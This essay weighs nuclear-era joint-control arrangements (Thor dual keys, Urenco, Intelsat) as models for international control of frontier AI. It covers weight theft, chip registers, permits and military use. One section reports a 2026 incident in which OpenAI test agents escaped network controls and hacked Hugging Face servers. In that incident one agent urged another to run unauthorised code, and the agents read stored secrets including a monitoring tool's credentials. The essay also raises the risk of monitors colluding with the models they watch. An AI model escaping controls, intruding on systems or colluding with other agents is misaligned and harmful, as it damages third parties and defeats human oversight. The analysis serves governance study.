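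*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives three reasons to reject the comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology matters mostly because of weapons. AI has no input as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium. The value of AI also rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's standing. The commentary recommends bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technologies.

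This critique applies to any scheme to stop AI from spreading. Joint control has a narrower purpose. Britain's key, for example, let it block a launch of the Thor missiles whether or not the Soviet Union had missiles of its own. But the spread of AI still matters, because a partner that can get an equivalent model elsewhere can ignore the others' refusal.

### Copies of the weights

American guards could count the warheads on a British base, but a count would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because somebody could copy the file and leave the original in place. Khan did the same when he copied the centrifuge reports and returned them. A file of a trillion one-byte weights would fit on a portable drive. Threshold encryption and similar locks protect only the copies that are still encrypted. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that once a developer releases a model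 openly, very little can be done about its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further.

Supporters of joint control reply that the file is useless without chips. Belfield points out that each of the goods nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have between one and three. The most advanced chips are fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, and he thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of their locations. The sites that use them are also much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need a data centre that uses 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people.

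AI Frontiers disputes this. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Belfield, writing a year earlier, thought smuggling was small in scale, but he conceded that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

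There is also no agreed amount of computing that makes a model dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency can define a "significant quantity" of uranium or plutonium from the physics of a bomb. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda argues that setting such a threshold is much harder for AI, because data, training methods and design matter too. The computing limits in MAGIC and in Forethought's plan differ by a factor of a thousand.

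Even so, the reply about chips is fairly strong for training. Partners who kept a register and inspected large sites would have a good chance of noticing if one secretly trained a successor to the joint model. The reply is much weaker for a finished model, because running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips than training, and a large partner would already have those chips for ordinary business. Protecting the finished model would depend mostly on security around the readable copies. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, not governments.

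### A model that runs all day

A missile crew needs the second key only once, to launch, but somebody must have an unlocked copy of an AI model for as long as people are using it. During that time, a lock on the stored weights does not restrain anyone.

Belfield describes two ways to put the lock on the chips instead. One is a version of the expiring permit, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it has a signed certificate. In the other, chips will not begin a training run until every party has approved it cryptographically. Both were still in development when he wrote.

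Frequent renewal creates many chances for deadlock. In the earlier example, in which nine governments each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, at least six agreed 91 percent of the time. If they had to renew a permit every week with the same odds, they would have about a 1 percent chance of getting through a year without a stoppage, and the chips would be idle for four or five weeks on average. Real governments would mostly repeat last week's answer, so stoppages would be rarer, but the renewals would then become a routine that nobody examined.

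A partner might also almost never dare to use its veto, because refusing to renew would switch off a widely used AI model and hurt its own citizens and companies along with everyone else's. An RAF officer who withheld his key would not have cut off anyone's electricity or shut down a hospital. The Dutch faced a milder version of this problem in 1978, when refusing to enlarge the Almelo plant could have brought enormous claims for damages.

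Approving training runs fits the missile precedent better. Belfield says that only a few companies can carry out a frontier run, and only once or twice a year, so each one is a distinct event with a clear start. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former American deputy national security adviser, who called for a "permissive action link for AI", and this is probably the closest equivalent. However, both governments knew what a Thor warhead would do, while developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so the partners would have to decide when they knew least. They would therefore also need a veto over deployment, when they would know more.

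### Private owners

Governments owned the warheads, and in 1964 the US government controlled every rocket that Intelsat's members could use, but private companies now build the leading AI systems and, according to Forethought, own almost all the specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. The Federation of American Scientists described a meeting in Washington in February 2026 at which several participants argued that the US government could not rely on direct state control of AI.

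The history gives some reason to think this obstacle is manageable. Comsat was a private company, and two German utilities together owned a third of Urenco while the governments kept control of its exports. Events since the February meeting suggest that the US government can control AI companies when it wants to. That June it made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its most advanced models and stopped OpenAI from releasing a new model to the public.

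Private ownership is therefore a bigger problem for the allies than for the United States. Washington can give orders to an American company, but an allied government would have to rely on Washington to bind the company by law and keep it bound. The company would also hold the readable weights and most of the expertise. Forethought notes that by 2025 governments had been seriously involved in regulating AI for only a year or two, compared with at least half a century of dealing with telecommunications. It adds that they would need to hire experts quickly. Without those experts, a joint committee would depend on its contractor even more than Intelsat's members depended on Comsat.

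*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes keeping AGI companies in private ownership and spreading that ownership more widely. Governments would encourage people around the world to buy shares in these companies and would protect the shares from expropriation. The paper argues that this would be more practical than a project modelled on Intelsat or CERN, especially if AGI arrives soon. This may be right, but shares mainly distribute profits. Areva owned half of the company that made Urenco's centrifuges but had no right to see the designs. Foreign shareholders in an AI company would have no veto over how Washington used the company's models unless a treaty gave them one, and the proposal treats further international agreements as optional.

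### Seven weeks at the top

The RAF kept its Thors for less than five years, which was short for a weapons system, but leading AI models are overtaken much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Intelsat's conferences took 27 months to agree on permanent terms, long enough for about 17 models to lead the index at seven weeks each.

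These figures make the problem look worse than it is for governments, because a model's lead also ends when its own developer releases a better one. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. An agreement that covered any model above a certain size would not need rewriting after each release, although somebody would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

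The pace of AI development weakens the comparison more by giving everyone alternatives. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Anyone can use some of them, such as GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released without restrictions in June 2026. If a joint project refused to deploy a model, outsiders might have an equivalent within a year, as might a partner that had voted to deploy it. A partner might not even wait, since the second-best model is also useful, whereas an ally without a warhead had nothing similar to use. Intelsat, by contrast, had a near-monopoly on international satellites for more than a decade.

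A veto over a particular model may therefore be useful for only a few months. Forethought thinks the ability to pause even for a few months at a time could still be hugely valuable if AI were improving very quickly. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about export controls, which give a government time that it must then use. But none of the historical partners needed to plan for a veto that would lose its value so soon.

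### What the allies hold

Fast progress helps the countries that supply chips. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations overtake them in years or even months. A country that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying new ones.

Forethought argues that this makes the United States more dependent on its allies than it was in the satellite era. In the 1960s it needed its partners' cooperation but not their technology. It now relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make AI chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines TSMC uses. The allies would therefore start from a better position than Britain or Italy did.

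US allies would have to act together to use American dependence on foreign chips as leverage. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, points out that Europe has money and industry but no frontier AI company and too little computing power to train a frontier model. Other democracies have researchers, chip suppliers or good sites for data centres, but no ally could build a competitive system with its own resources. Forethought concedes that the dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

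This influence also works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, American companies would have fewer new chips in a year or two, but every model already running would keep running. The threat is much more useful for getting good terms at the start, as Britain did after Sputnik, than for stopping a particular use later. Allies that wanted a lasting veto would need to trade their temporary advantage for something permanent, such as their own staff and locks in the data centres, while Washington still needed their chips.

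### Civil and military uses

Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the uranium-235. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no equivalent test, because the same system that helps chemists design medicines could help a terrorist make a poison. Intelsat's members avoided this problem because their armed forces used separate satellites. Forethought expects AGI to be much more important militarily than satellites were, with uses in intelligence, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. American export rules kept Intelsat from getting technical information about military satellites, and would be a more serious obstacle for AI.

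The nuclear cases did not separate good uses from bad ones as neatly as this contrast suggests. A centrifuge can make fuel or bomb material, so Urenco's partners relied on inspections and promises as well as on the machines, and Britain now wants the same technology for its submarines. The Thor agreement did not need to separate good uses from bad ones, because both governments had to consent to every launch. Partners could likewise insist on approving every important use of an AI model. Hatz cites a study that draws on the 1987 treaty banning a class of American and Soviet missiles, and recommends designing AI systems so that inspectors can tell permitted ones from restricted ones.

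Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few trusted countries, which would reduce the risk of sharing military secrets but would not settle who controls military use. Under Forethought's plan, members would stop training frontier models outside the project, so the American armed forces could not build a separate system as they did in the 1960s. They would have to either get an exemption or accept the partners' veto over their best AI. No supplier in the historical cases accepted such a veto over its main capability.

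A military exemption would be far more damaging for AI than it was for enrichment. If Britain wants uranium for its submarines without using Urenco's plants, it has to build another plant, and its partners can see it doing so. With AI, an exemption would mean giving the Pentagon a copy of the weights. The partners would still have a veto over the other copies, but not over the one that worried them most. This is probably the hardest difference for an Intelsat-style project to overcome.

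### Systems that act

Thor's designers had to prevent unauthorised launches by people, but not attempts by the missile itself to get round the keys. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the controls that kept them off the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were looking for help with test problems that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI described dangerous actions "that no human directed".

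Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. Much of the detail about OpenAI comes from the company itself. Two independent research groups published reports on the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters.

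The incident matters for joint control because the shared technology could do something that every keyholder would have refused to authorize. A cryptographic key is also a stored secret, like the 956 that the agents could read. If a joint project stored its keys on computers that its models could reach, the models might be able to unlock themselves. Splitting the key among several governments would help if each kept its share off the project's network.

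The test was unusual, since OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI also stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing. The nuclear comparison is more useful if the agents are compared to the crew instead of the missile. Kennedy's science adviser wanted coded locks partly to stop a deranged individual. The United States also vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons, and Panda considers that principle worth extending to the people who run powerful AI.

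Seen this way, the incident repeats two old problems. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these were. The company discovered the intrusion only after an alert on 19 July. In the Khan affair, too, people noticed something wrong long before anybody acted.

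The other problem is that AI agents may not act independently of each other. Two officers are a safeguard because they are unlikely to conspire, and at the Thor sites each got his orders through his own government's channel. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but pooled their discoveries and divided up the work. When one agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. Forethought hopes that AI could monitor whether a shared model is doing military work. After the events of July 2026, governments would have to show that the monitor would not cooperate with the model it was watching.

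Adding keyholders would not solve this, because a vote among governments restrains the governments and not the AI system. The partners would also need a way to see what the system is doing and stop it quickly, even when none of them has broken the agreement.

### Which features carry over

| Feature of the historical cases | Chips and data centres | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Partners can count what they share | Yes, with a register and inspections | No |
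| A key controls a step that nobody can skip | Yes, at the start of a large training run | Only while every copy is encrypted |
| Nothing happens unless the partners consent | Yes, if the chips need renewed permits | Only while every copy is encrypted |
| Partners have their own staff on site | Yes | Partly, since staff can check who has access |
| Users can operate it without learning how to make it | Yes | Yes, if the weights stay with the developer |
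| The strongest party needs something from its partners | Yes, for now | No |
| Inspectors can tell civil from military products | No | No |
| The terms can stay the same for years | No | No |
| Only people can get round the controls | No | No |

Of the precedents' features, black-box supply carries over best to model weights. Most people already use advanced models through the developer's computers and never receive the weights, much as the operator of an enrichment plant uses centrifuges without seeing the designs. The protection is weaker than Urenco's, because a customer can collect a model's answers and use them to train an imitation. This arrangement also leaves the developer in full control, so the partners have no say over the technology.

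Staff on site would have to do more than they did at the Thor bases, where they guarded objects. In an AI data centre they would need to know who could read the weights, where copies had gone and whether anybody had altered the chips. Belfield describes a remote check in which partners would send a chip a coded message and time its reply. A chip moved to another continent would take longer to respond. This would help find missing chips, but there is no similar test for a missing copy of the weights.

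The bottom three rows would need new rules. Partners could let a technical body change the computing limit between conferences to keep the agreement up to date. That body would then decide which models the agreement covered, a decision Urenco's founders would have kept for a unanimous committee. If the body also had to be unanimous, one government could block any change to the limit until it no longer covered the models that mattered, or covered so many that nobody enforced it.
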